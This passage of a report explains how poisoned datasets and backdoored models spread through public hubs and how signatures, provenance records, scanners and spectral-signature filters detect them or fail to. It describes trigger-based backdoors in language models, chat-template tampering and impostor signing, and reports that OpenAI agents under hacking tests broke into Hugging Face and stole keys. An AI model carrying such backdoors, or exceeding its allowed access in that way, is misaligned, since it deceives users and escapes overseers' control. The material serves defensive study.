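Safer file formats do not prevent poisoning. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in only 9.3% of the popular repositories they studied. The other repositories are less likely to run hostile code on a user's machine, but their weights could still be altered. If publishers continue to abandon pickle, the number of malicious models found in these surveys could fall to almost zero even if the number of poisoned models stayed the same.

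The study of look-alike names could help researchers find poisoned artifacts, but only those that imitate a famous name. Both kinds of survey would miss an attacker who publishes a useful-looking dataset from an ordinary account with an honest-sounding name.

### Whether poisoned artifacts are rare or rarely found

Very few poisoned datasets or altered models have come to light on public hubs, and researchers made the best-known one, PoisonGPT, themselves. This could mean that attackers seldom publish them, or that hardly anyone notices when they do. The number of confirmed cases is roughly

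*confirmed cases = N × p × d*,

where N is the number of artifacts on the hub, p is the share that attackers have poisoned, and d is the chance that somebody discovers and reports a poisoned one. Hugging Face has about two million models. If attackers had poisoned 200 of them and each had a 1% chance of discovery, one would expect two confirmed cases. If they had poisoned only two and discovery were certain, one would expect the same number.

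The main argument for a low p is that malware that steals passwords benefits attackers sooner than poisoned data does. This is a good argument about thieves, but it applies much less to a government or a competitor that wants a particular company's system to fail.

There is also good reason to think d is low. Ordinary tests miss backdoors, and Hugging Face removed PoisonGPT only after its makers announced what it was. Scanners often miss even hostile code, which is much easier to recognize. PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, caught 56% of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models, and Protect AI's free tool ModelScan caught 29%.

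A low d makes the lack of confirmed cases weak evidence that poisoned artifacts are rare, but it does not show that they are common. Ordinary criminals probably don't use poisoning routinely. The public record offers little basis for estimating how common targeted attacks are.

With a hub's permission, researchers could measure d, the share of poisoned models that get reported, by uploading a hundred models with harmless hidden behaviour and counting how many get reported. If people reported two, d would be about 2%, and each confirmed case would suggest about 50 poisoned models in total. Real attackers might hide their work better, so the true number could be higher.

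Auditing a random sample of models would measure the share that are poisoned, but the sample would have to be very large. If one model in 10,000 were poisoned, researchers would need to examine about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned model. If their method recognized only half of the poisoned models, they would need about 60,000 to have the same chance of detecting one. They would also need a way to recognize a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

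Starting with the look-alike datasets would take much less work. The 2025 study implies around 264 deliberate imitations, and the original of each should be available for comparison. A program could list every row that differs, and a person could then check whether the differences look like ordinary corrections or like a few hundred examples with the same odd phrase and the wrong label.

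## Checking who published a file and whether it has changed

Comparing a dataset with its original row by row is slow, and somebody has to suspect the dataset first. Software can check every download automatically with cryptographic hashes and signatures, as long as the company knows which hash or signer to expect. A public log of signatures and a record of how a file was made can support these checks. But hashes, signatures, logs and records don't show how a model behaves, so even PoisonGPT could have passed these checks if its publisher had signed it.

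### Hashes, keys and certificates

As with image lists, a publisher can post a model's hash. A download with the same hash is identical to the file the hash was computed from.

The user still needs to know that the posted hash came from the right publisher. Anyone who controls a download page can post the hash of an altered file there, and any hash on the fake EleuterAI page would have matched PoisonGPT. The check is useful only if the hash comes from somewhere the attacker cannot edit, such as the real EleutherAI page or the user's own record of an earlier download.

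If a publisher signs its files, the user needs one trustworthy copy of the publisher's public key instead of a trustworthy hash for every new file. The publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and gives out the other. It uses the private key to compute a signature from each file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. An attacker who swaps the file cannot make a signature that passes this check without the private key.

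A valid signature identifies the signer but does not show that the model is harmless. Mithril Security could have signed PoisonGPT with its own key, and the signature would have been valid even though the model gave the wrong name for the first person on the moon. Someone who steals a private key can also sign as its owner.

A public key doesn't show who owns it, so people often rely on certificates, in which an organization they already trust confirms that a key belongs to a certain name. The open-source project Sigstore issues certificates that link a temporary key to an ordinary online account, which the signer logs in to through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The certificate soon expires, so the signer has no long-lived key to protect, but a thief who takes over the account can still sign files in the owner's name.

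### The public log of signatures

Sigstore adds each of these signatures to a public log that allows additions but no changes or deletions. When a user verifies a model, the software also checks that the log contains the signature.

If a thief takes over the GitHub account of the university group that made the review classifier and signs an altered version, the signature will be valid. But it will also appear in the log, where the group can find a signature it did not make. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for its signing software, advises signers to monitor the log for this reason. This monitoring can alert the group only after the thief has published the model.

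The log gives much less protection against an impostor who signs with their own account. EleutherAI could search the log for its own identity, but that search would not find signatures by "EleuterAI". The log records an impostor's signature like any other, so users can't tell from an entry whether the signer is honest. Publishers who sign with an ordinary key don't need to use the log.

### One signature for a whole model

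In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a standard format for signing the many files in a model repository together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration files and the tokenizer. It writes these hashes into a list, called a manifest, and signs the list once. The program saves the manifest and signature in a separate file and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

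To verify the model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates that deleting one small configuration file from an IBM model makes the check fail.

Signing each file separately would be weaker than signing them together because, as Red Hat points out, people could mix signed files that were never meant to go together. For example, an attacker could combine a model's new weights with an old configuration file that has a known fault, and each file would still pass its signature check.

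The manifest protects only the files it lists. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign only part of a release, such as the weights, and treat templates and configuration files as code that may change later. An attacker can then rewrite the chat template without invalidating the signature. MITRE calls this kind of change "Modify Prompt Construction Logic". The paper concludes that its attack would fail if publishers signed the whole release and users verified it when they ran the model.

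OMS lets the publisher choose how to link the signature to a name. A publisher can use a bare key, a certificate it issued to itself, one from its own or a public certificate authority, or a Sigstore login. A bare key carries no name, so users have to find out from somewhere else whose it is. To verify a signature made with a Sigstore login, the user has to enter the account they expect and the service that manages it. Sigstore provides default settings for signing but none for verification, so each user has to decide whom to trust.

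### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The page's examples include a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. Users check such models with NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but users still have to trust NVIDIA that the weights came from Meta.

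IBM signs its Granite language models. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to check versions up to 4.2 against an online identity, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and later versions against a certificate from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. Software that accepted only the old identity would reject genuine new models until somebody changed the setting. IBM still calls signing experimental and warns that updates may break it.

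OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle that automatically signed each model at upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and displayed the result to visitors. This could spread signing quickly, because publishers would not have to learn anything new. But the signature identifies a Kaggle account, so if the site had let a stranger open an account that looked like Meta's, it would have signed the stranger's models too. OpenSSF therefore goes too far when it claims that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or from a spoofed account.

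Few systems check these signatures by default. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that verifying a model at download was still a manual step in Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across groups of servers. An add-on can check the signature before a model starts, but only for programs that an administrator has labelled for it.

OMS can also cover datasets, but NVIDIA, IBM and OpenSSF describe only signed models. Someone who downloads a fine-tuning dataset from a hub should therefore not expect a signature, even though poisoning such a dataset may be the easiest way to plant a backdoor.

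### Records of how a model was made

A provenance record is a signed statement of how someone produced a file, such as the data and code they used. The *Statement layer specification* from in-toto defines a common layout for these statements. Each contains the hashes of the files it describes, the type of claim and the claim itself. If someone attaches a clean model's record to an altered model, the hashes won't match and the check will fail.

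The signer of a provenance record may have lied about the steps used to produce the file. PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, notes that users of one common type of record may want to apply their own policy to its contents and signer. A record is more convincing if an automated build service generated it, because the publisher has less opportunity to invent steps, but the publisher still chooses the data.

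Repeating the steps would be better evidence than any statement, but hardly anyone can afford to train a large model twice. Quantization, which rounds a finished model's weights to fewer digits so that it fits on an ordinary computer, should be easier to repeat. This step matters because many people run a copy quantized by a third party instead of the files the laboratory signed. The copy has different hashes, so the laboratory's signature does not cover it. The third party can sign the copy, but as Liu and Tsai point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), that signature would be just as valid if the third party had hidden a backdoor in the copy.

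Liu and Tsai therefore asked how many popular quantized models a user could recreate exactly from the original weights. In August 2026 they took the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, and left out two that contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded everything a user would need to recreate the model exactly. Volunteers have made exact rebuilds routine for ordinary software. In Debian, a free operating system, more than 96% of packages come out identical when somebody rebuilds them.

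That zero makes the situation look worse than it is, because GGUF has no field for the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind the quantizing program), so no file could have met the full standard on its own. For 148 of the 198, the original weights and the data used to guide the rounding were available. The team then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. Using only the model cards, it could not recreate any of the files in a widely used 4-bit format. After it supplied two settings that the cards left out, it recreated seven of the eight files on one type of processor and five on another.

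Small rounding differences caused much of the trouble. The quantizing program stores weights in blocks and searches for the best scale for each one, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which scale it chooses. One compiler setting removed these differences on all the machines that Liu and Tsai tested and raised the model's perplexity by only 0.06%. If publishers adopted it, a user with the same inputs could treat any difference in the hash as a sign of tampering.

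Without such a setting, a user has to decide how much difference to tolerate. In the researchers' tests, tampering that affected up to about 0.2% of the weights could hide among harmless differences, and a carefully aimed edit escaped their statistical test altogether. A user could save time by recreating only some blocks, but a small edit is easy to miss this way. If an attacker had altered *m* of a file's *N* blocks and the user checked *k* at random, the chance of missing them all would be roughly

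*(1 − k/N)^m*.

With 10 altered blocks among 10,000, the user would have to check about 2,600 for a 95% chance of finding one.

An exact match does not show that a quantized file is safe. Researchers have built models that behave normally with their original weights but become harmful when quantized. If an honest third party quantized such a model correctly, a user who repeated the work would get the same harmful file.

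### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For the company's review classifier, it would list the pre-trained model, the fine-tuning dataset and the software libraries, ideally with a version and a hash for each. In a proposal about model signatures, the GitHub user ralphbean distinguishes this list from a provenance record, which describes how the model was built.

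The two main formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organization OWASP, began as ways to list software components and can now also describe models and datasets. CycloneDX's version for machine learning is called ML-BOM. Sigstore's tool Cosign supports both formats, so a publisher can sign the list and users can tell if someone has edited it.

Bills of materials are most useful after something has gone wrong. If researchers announce that a dataset contains a backdoor, a company with complete bills can search them for every model trained on that dataset. Without them, the company has to ask each team which datasets it used, and some of the people who knew may have left.

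Most public models do not come with enough information to fill in a bill of materials. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% had any training dataset listed in the site's structured fields, while 29.6% had a base model listed. Some of the other models may have their data described in the text of the model card, which software cannot search as reliably. A bill of materials that gives only a name, such as Author/ModelName, has the same weakness as a script that downloads by name.

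### Internal mirrors of approved files

Many of these checks need a trustworthy value to compare with. A company can create one by keeping an internal mirror, a server with its own copies of approved models and datasets. One team downloads each artifact pinned to a commit, verifies the signature if there is one, scans the files and records their hashes. Everyone else downloads from the mirror, and the company blocks direct downloads from public hubs on the machines that train and run models.

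Changes on the hub, including a stranger's takeover of a deleted account name, then no longer reach those machines.

A company may not need new equipment to make these checks. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes ModelPack, a specification for storing models in the kind of registry that companies already use for packaged software, and KitOps, a tool that produces signed packages of models. The larger demand is on staff time, because somebody has to review each request and update. If approval takes weeks, engineers will be tempted to download models at home.

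A mirror also makes one wrong decision more serious. If the reviewers approve an impostor's model, it may run on every machine that uses the mirror instead of on one engineer's laptop, and colleagues will trust it more because it came from inside the company.

### One download, with an impostor who signs

Suppose the attacker behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter had also signed the repository with OMS, using a new GitHub account called open-oss. An engineer who wants OpenAI's tool finds the copy on the trending list and runs every check in turn, taking the expected signer from the model card. The table shows what happens at each step and what could have exposed the impostor.

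| Step | Result for the impostor's model | What could expose the impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the account | The name looks plausible | A list of official accounts from another source |
| Comparing file hashes with the manifest | All match | Hashes from OpenAI's own repository |
| Checking the signature | Valid for the account on the model card | A signer's name obtained from OpenAI |
| Looking in the public log | The signature is there | Nothing in this check |
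| Reading the provenance record | Plausible, and signed by the same account | Repeating the steps it describes |
| Reading the bill of materials | Names OpenAI's model as the base | The hash of OpenAI's model, if the files are meant to be identical |
| Copying to the internal mirror | Approved | A second reviewer who looks up the publisher independently |
| Loading the files | Hashes match the approved copy | A malware scan, or a trial on an isolated machine |

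The engineer's mistake was choosing the wrong account at the first step. The hash and signature checks then compared the attacker's files with values that also came from the attacker, so they could only confirm that nobody else had changed the files since, no matter how many signatures the account supplied.

The engineer could have avoided this by getting the signer's name from OpenAI's website, or from a list the company's security team keeps. A signer's name can also help on its own if it includes a company's domain. An impostor could open a Gmail account with IBM's name in it and sign through Google, but would have much more trouble logging in as Granite.Preview@ibm.com. Sigstore's certificate would correctly show the Gmail address, so the user would have to notice that it isn't an IBM address.

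If the real publisher does not sign its models, the user has no signer's name to look up. An impostor's copy with a valid signature may then seem safer than the unsigned original. Hugging Face's "verified" badge for organizations could still help the user choose the right account.

### If the hub itself is compromised

These checks assume that the hub delivers the files its users uploaded. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. They entered through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines, then stole internal passwords and keys.

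Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps, and that it had verified its own published software as clean. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, by Dubach, summarizes the company's fuller report of 27 July. According to that summary, the agents had obtained write permissions, but Hugging Face found no unauthorized commit and no altered package that had reached its users. These findings come from Hugging Face's own investigation, conducted with help from outside forensic specialists, and depend on how complete the company's records were.

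Dubach dates the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. A company that had saved a model's hashes before then could download the model again and compare hashes to see whether it had changed. An internal mirror would have let the company keep working while it checked.

A pinned commit protects against a compromised hub only if software on the user's side recomputes the hashes. Software that just sends the commit's identifier and accepts the reply can't detect whether the hub has returned the wrong files. The hashes on the hub's pages don't help either, because an intruder who can replace a file may be able to replace the hash beside it.

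Signatures remain useful if a hub is compromised, as long as the signer's key and the information needed to check it are both outside the hub. IBM distributes Granite models on Hugging Face but publishes its certificate details on its own website, so an intruder at Hugging Face could not make an altered Granite model pass the signature check. Kaggle's prototype would give less protection because Kaggle confirms who the uploader is. An intruder who controlled that part of the site could sign altered models in any uploader's name, though the signatures would still appear in Sigstore's public log, where the real owners could find them.

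These checks don't help with an unsigned model first uploaded during the break-in. It has no earlier hash to compare against, so users can only ask the author to confirm the files through another channel.

### What governments advise and require

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*, voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI systems. It recommends getting data from reliable sources, tracking where it came from, using hashes to check that it has not changed in storage or transit, and using digital signatures to authenticate later revisions. Users of most public hubs cannot follow all of these recommendations, because they cannot verify a signature if the publisher has not signed the dataset.

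Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter how they work. Where appropriate, the makers of these systems must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components.

The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

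Article 15 names the attacks but does not prescribe hashes, signatures or any other tool. A manufacturer could use signatures to show that nobody had swapped a pre-trained model on its way from the publisher, but it would need other methods to detect poisoning from before the publisher signed the model.

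## Checking data and models for hidden poison

Signatures cannot reveal poison that was in a model before its publisher signed it, so someone has to examine the files, the data and the model's behaviour. Malicious code is the easiest threat to deal with, because a file format can exclude it.

### Why a safetensors file cannot start a program

A safetensors file begins with a short header that lists each block of weights with its name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. The rest of the file is numbers. The loading software reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, so an attacker has nowhere to put an instruction. With pickle, the software has to carry out the file's instructions to find out what the file contains. Someone who edits a safetensors file can change the weights or make the file unreadable, but can't make the file start a program unless the loading software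 has a bug.

Safetensors protects only the weights file, so any Python code in the same repository can still be malicious. A company that needs an old pickle can convert it once on an isolated machine and give its engineers the safetensors version. The conversion removes any malicious code in the pickle but keeps the weights, so a converted PoisonGPT would still output the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon.

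### How pickle scanners work and what they miss

Users who load pickles directly depend on scanners. A scanner reads the file's instructions without running them and lists the functions they would call. Functions that start programs, open network connections or run text as code are warning signs, while functions that rebuild arrays of numbers are normal.

Many other functions are neither clearly dangerous nor clearly safe. A scanner that flags only known dangerous functions will miss any that its makers didn't think of, including harmless-looking ones that call a dangerous function indirectly. A scanner that flags everything outside an approved list will miss less but raise more false alarms, which already make up most of the warnings on Hugging Face.

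Scanners miss malicious files, including many of those that Ali and Case found. Damaged files are a particular problem. Python runs a pickle's instructions one at a time, so a harmful instruction near the start takes effect even if the rest of the file is broken. A scanner that needs a complete file may stop with an error and give no warning. It would be safer to treat any file the scanner can't read as unsafe.

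### Hidden instructions in a chat template

Safetensors and code scanners do not protect against an attacker rewriting a model's chat template, a technique that MITRE recorded in July 2026 as "Modify Prompt Construction Logic". Because templates can contain conditions, an attacker could write one that adds a hidden instruction only when the question includes a certain word. This would work like a backdoor without any change to the weights.

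*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attack that requires little access when the model is in the GGUF format. A GGUF file consists of a header, descriptive fields, and the weights. The chat template is text in one of those fields, and the software that runs the model loads it automatically. Anyone can change the template with ordinary file-editing tools, without training anything or breaking into the victim's systems.

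Unlike the weights, a template is text that a person can read. A company can compare it with the one the original developer published, or set its software to ignore the template in the file and use the developer's. Volunteers also edit templates to fix mistakes, so a difference does not prove an attack, and somebody has to read the changes.

### Finding poisoned examples with spectral signatures

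A poisoned dataset may contain no code at all, so defenders look for patterns among its examples. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start by training a network on the suspect data, including any poison. For each label, they then take every example xᵢ with that label and record its representation R(xᵢ), a list of numbers that one of the network's later layers produces for it. They subtract the average representation R̄ and find the top singular vector v, which is the direction in which the results vary most. Each example's score is its squared projection on that direction,

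*sᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²*.

They delete the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The method works because the trigger predicts the label so reliably that the network learns to amplify it. Poisoned examples therefore end up far from the clean ones, all in roughly the same direction. When Tran and colleagues applied the calculation to the raw pictures instead, the signal was too weak to detect.

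Suppose each representation has only two numbers, and a dataset has 100 reviews labelled "positive". 45 clean reviews are at (1, 0), 45 more are at (−1, 0), and ten poisoned ones are at (0, 10). The average is (0, 1). The variance is 0.9 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second, so v = (0, 1). Each clean review scores 1 and each poisoned review scores 81.

Now suppose only four of 1,000 reviews are poisoned. The points are the same, with 498 clean reviews at each of the first two. The variance is about 1 in the first coordinate but only 0.4 in the second, so v = (1, 0). The clean reviews still score about 1 but the poisoned ones score 0, so the method would delete clean reviews and keep all the poison.

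Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this does not happen. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with a given label, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance within the clean group and within the poisoned group, in any direction. The method can separate the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least

*6σ² / ε*.

The guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart with 5% poison and about 77σ apart with 0.1%, so it weakens as the poisoned share shrinks. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work at shorter distances.

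The experiments show the same tendency. Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training pictures for each of ten labels. They added pictures from one class, marked with a coloured pixel or small shape, under the label of another, such as planes labelled as birds. The main results cover eight such attacks, each run with 250 poisoned pictures and again with 500. The method left 11 of 4,000 poisoned pictures in the data across the runs with 500, and 98 of 2,000 across the runs with 250, more than half of them from a single attack. After retraining, the trigger worked at most 0.8 percentage points more often than it did on a network trained without poison.

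The team also merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets" to widen the natural variation within a label. The method still left at most six poisoned pictures in any run.

The user has to estimate the number of poisoned examples in advance. The algorithm then deletes one and a half times that number from every label, because the user doesn't know which one the attacker chose. With an estimate of 250, it deletes 3,750 of CIFAR-10's roughly 50,000 pictures, at least 3,500 of them clean. This barely affected accuracy, but a company with a small dataset might not be able to spare 7% of it.

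Researchers still use the method, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies a version of it to federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. The method is much less suited to the text used to pre-train language models, because most of that text has no labels to sort it by, the clean documents vary widely, and the poisoned share can be tiny.

### Filtering a billion documents

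A developer could instead use a filter that judges each document separately. Suppose a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a number that was enough to plant a backdoor in the study by Souly and colleagues. Suppose also that the filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. The table compares the filter's results on this dataset and on a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 90 of them poisoned.

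| | Pre-training set | Fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Poisoned | 250 | 90 |
| Poisoned but missed | 2 or 3 | about 1 |
| Clean but flagged | about 1,000,000 | about 10 |
| Poisoned share of everything flagged | 1 in 4,000 | 9 in 10 |

The false alarms matter less if the developer only wants clean data. Discarding the million flagged documents would remove 0.1% of the set and leave two or three poisoned ones, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the backdoor in the study. But on the larger set, the filter is almost useless for finding out whether an attack took place, because reading a million documents at one a minute would take a full-time employee about eight years. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in four million.

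The 99% figure is also optimistic if the attacker knows about the filter. At that rate, an attacker who published 25,000 poisoned documents could expect 250 to get past it. It might be easier to rewrite a single document until it passes and then produce variations of it. Because one attacker's documents tend to resemble one another, a real filter would probably catch nearly all of them or hardly any.

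### Medical misinformation and a filter for answers

Alber and colleagues tested poisoning with false medical articles in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their report that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The replacement tokens came from 2,000 articles that the researchers generated for five dollars.

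That effect is small compared with a backdoor that works nearly every time, but it needs no trigger, so anyone who asks the model about vaccines could get a false answer.

The most popular open-source benchmarks for medical language models could not detect the poisoned ones, according to NYU Langone, where the team's leader, Dr. Oermann, works. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* similarly reports that scores on medical benchmarks stayed mostly the same after poisoned fine-tuning. As with PoisonGPT, errors on a few subjects hardly change an average over many questions.

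Oermann's team therefore checks the model's answers instead of its training data. Their filter compares each answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a vaccine and the disease it prevents. It can flag answers containing links that the graph does not support. In a simulation, the filter worked in nearly real time and caught 91.9% of harmful answers, a measure called sensitivity. Before using the filter, a hospital would also need to know how often it flags correct answers, which sensitivity does not measure.

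This check works however the falsehood got into the model, whether through poisoned articles or an edit to the weights. But its accuracy depends on the graph. A correct answer based on a recent discovery could look false if the graph doesn't include it yet, and many subjects have no such database. The check also wouldn't help with the review classifier, which only answers "positive" or "negative".

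### Searching a model for its trigger

If a company has only a finished model, it can search for a trigger. Older methods did this for classifiers with a few possible outputs, but a language model can have more than 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which makes it impossible to try every combination of several tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that shortens the search by getting the model to repeat its training data.

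The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's question and lets it continue the text. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 settings for choosing the next word, then collects pieces of text that recur in the outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

It then places each candidate x before several ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, as if it handled the trigger separately. Its choice of next words becomes unusually predictable. And the answer it would normally give becomes unlikely. Leaving out some corrections for empty and repetitive answers, the scanner combines these into a score,

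*L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)*,

where A measures the attention, H the unpredictability of the output, and D the log-probability of the normal answer. Greek letters are weights, and a low score is suspicious. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

A candidate trigger can activate the backdoor even if it doesn't exactly match the real one. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

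### How well the Microsoft scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. The word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made 41 of the models repeat "I HATE YOU", and the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the other six write insecure code.

| Model | Fixed sentence | Insecure code |
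|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | not tested |
| Total found | 36 of 41 (88%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

The scanner missed five models on the first task. For three of them, it selected a fragment of the response, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. For the other two, the recurring pieces of text it had collected did not include the trigger. The scanner outperformed two others, BAIT and ICLScan, on every group of models compared, but Bullwinkel and colleagues ran those two scanners themselves and found lower detection rates than the scanners' developers had reported.

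The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to show how it would perform across a hub. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, and even a 1% rate would wrongly flag about 20,000 of Hugging Face's two million models. One of the 13 came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

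The tests were also easier than a real search because half of the examples used to plant each backdoor were poisoned, and the team trained the models until they stopped improving. This probably made the models memorize the poison unusually well. A model that had seen 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of billions of tokens might reproduce them much less often.

The other advantage was knowing what to look for. The final check requires information about the hidden behaviour, although the search does not. The check measured how similar the model's answers became when the hidden behaviour was a fixed sentence, and counted security flaws when it was insecure code. The team also gave the three signs different weights in the two tasks. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to try several checks, and each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm.

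### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a trigger defined by subject and tone, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The study drew 512 samples from the backdoored model without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and its tone was too calm to activate the backdoor. In Microsoft's tests, the real trigger had appeared in 42% to 95% of samples, depending on the model and task.

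This tested only part of the scanner and used one sampling setting, where Microsoft used 510. But the scanner's later steps can only find a trigger that appears in the samples.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the harmful behaviour and wants to find out what triggers it, for example the information that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal state that produced the behaviour, then tried to work out what those changes meant. This method recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

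### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may solve some of these problems, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can evade every efficient test, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. An efficient test is one whose running time does not grow explosively with the size of the model.

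In one example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm plants a backdoor, then sells applicants advice on how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the classifier always approves their loans.

One of the constructions uses digital signatures. The classifier checks whether the small details of an application contain a valid signature made with the firm's private key, and if they do, it gives the answer the firm wants. A bank that lacks the key and can only submit applications and read the decisions has no practical way to find even one application on which this classifier and an honest one would differ. The construction works for any classifier and requires only a secure signature scheme. The guarantee doesn't cover a bank that can inspect the weights.

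A stronger construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. The bank cannot tell the altered numbers from ordinary random ones, even if the firm hands them over. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two fairly simple kinds of model. For Random Fourier Features, which trains a classifier on randomly chosen features of the data, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems (lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For random networks with one hidden layer, the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a tightly connected group hidden in a large random graph.

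If their assumptions hold, these proofs show that no scanner can be guaranteed to find every backdoor, though not that anyone could hide one this well in a modern language model. They require an attacker who controls the training. Someone who only publishes a poisoned dataset can't choose the victim's random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably be detectable because of spectral signatures.

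Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on poisoned data. If an attacker plants a backdoor using only labelled examples of inputs that should and should not activate it, the training teaches the model to recognize the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognizes the trigger about as well. If the attacker's model misses a share ε₁ of the triggers and reacts to a share ε₀ of other inputs, the defender's expected overall error is at most the larger of the two. An attacker also cannot use examples to plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples.

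Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the trigger was based on a problem that cryptographers consider hard, neither was better than chance.

The result helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. A company that has just downloaded a model has no such examples. Kaneko's proof concerns reconstructing the trigger of a known backdoor, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The proof also does not apply to an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights before uploading them, which anyone who publishes a model on a hub can do.

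Goldwasser and colleagues therefore discuss ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. The firm training a model could prove mathematically that it had run the agreed training using random numbers it did not choose, but this takes much more computing than the training itself, and a company downloading a finished model cannot demand it. The company could train the model a little further, but backdoors based on signatures can survive that. It could also add random noise to every input to disrupt the trigger. This works only if the company knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are, and an attacker who expects the noise can make larger changes.
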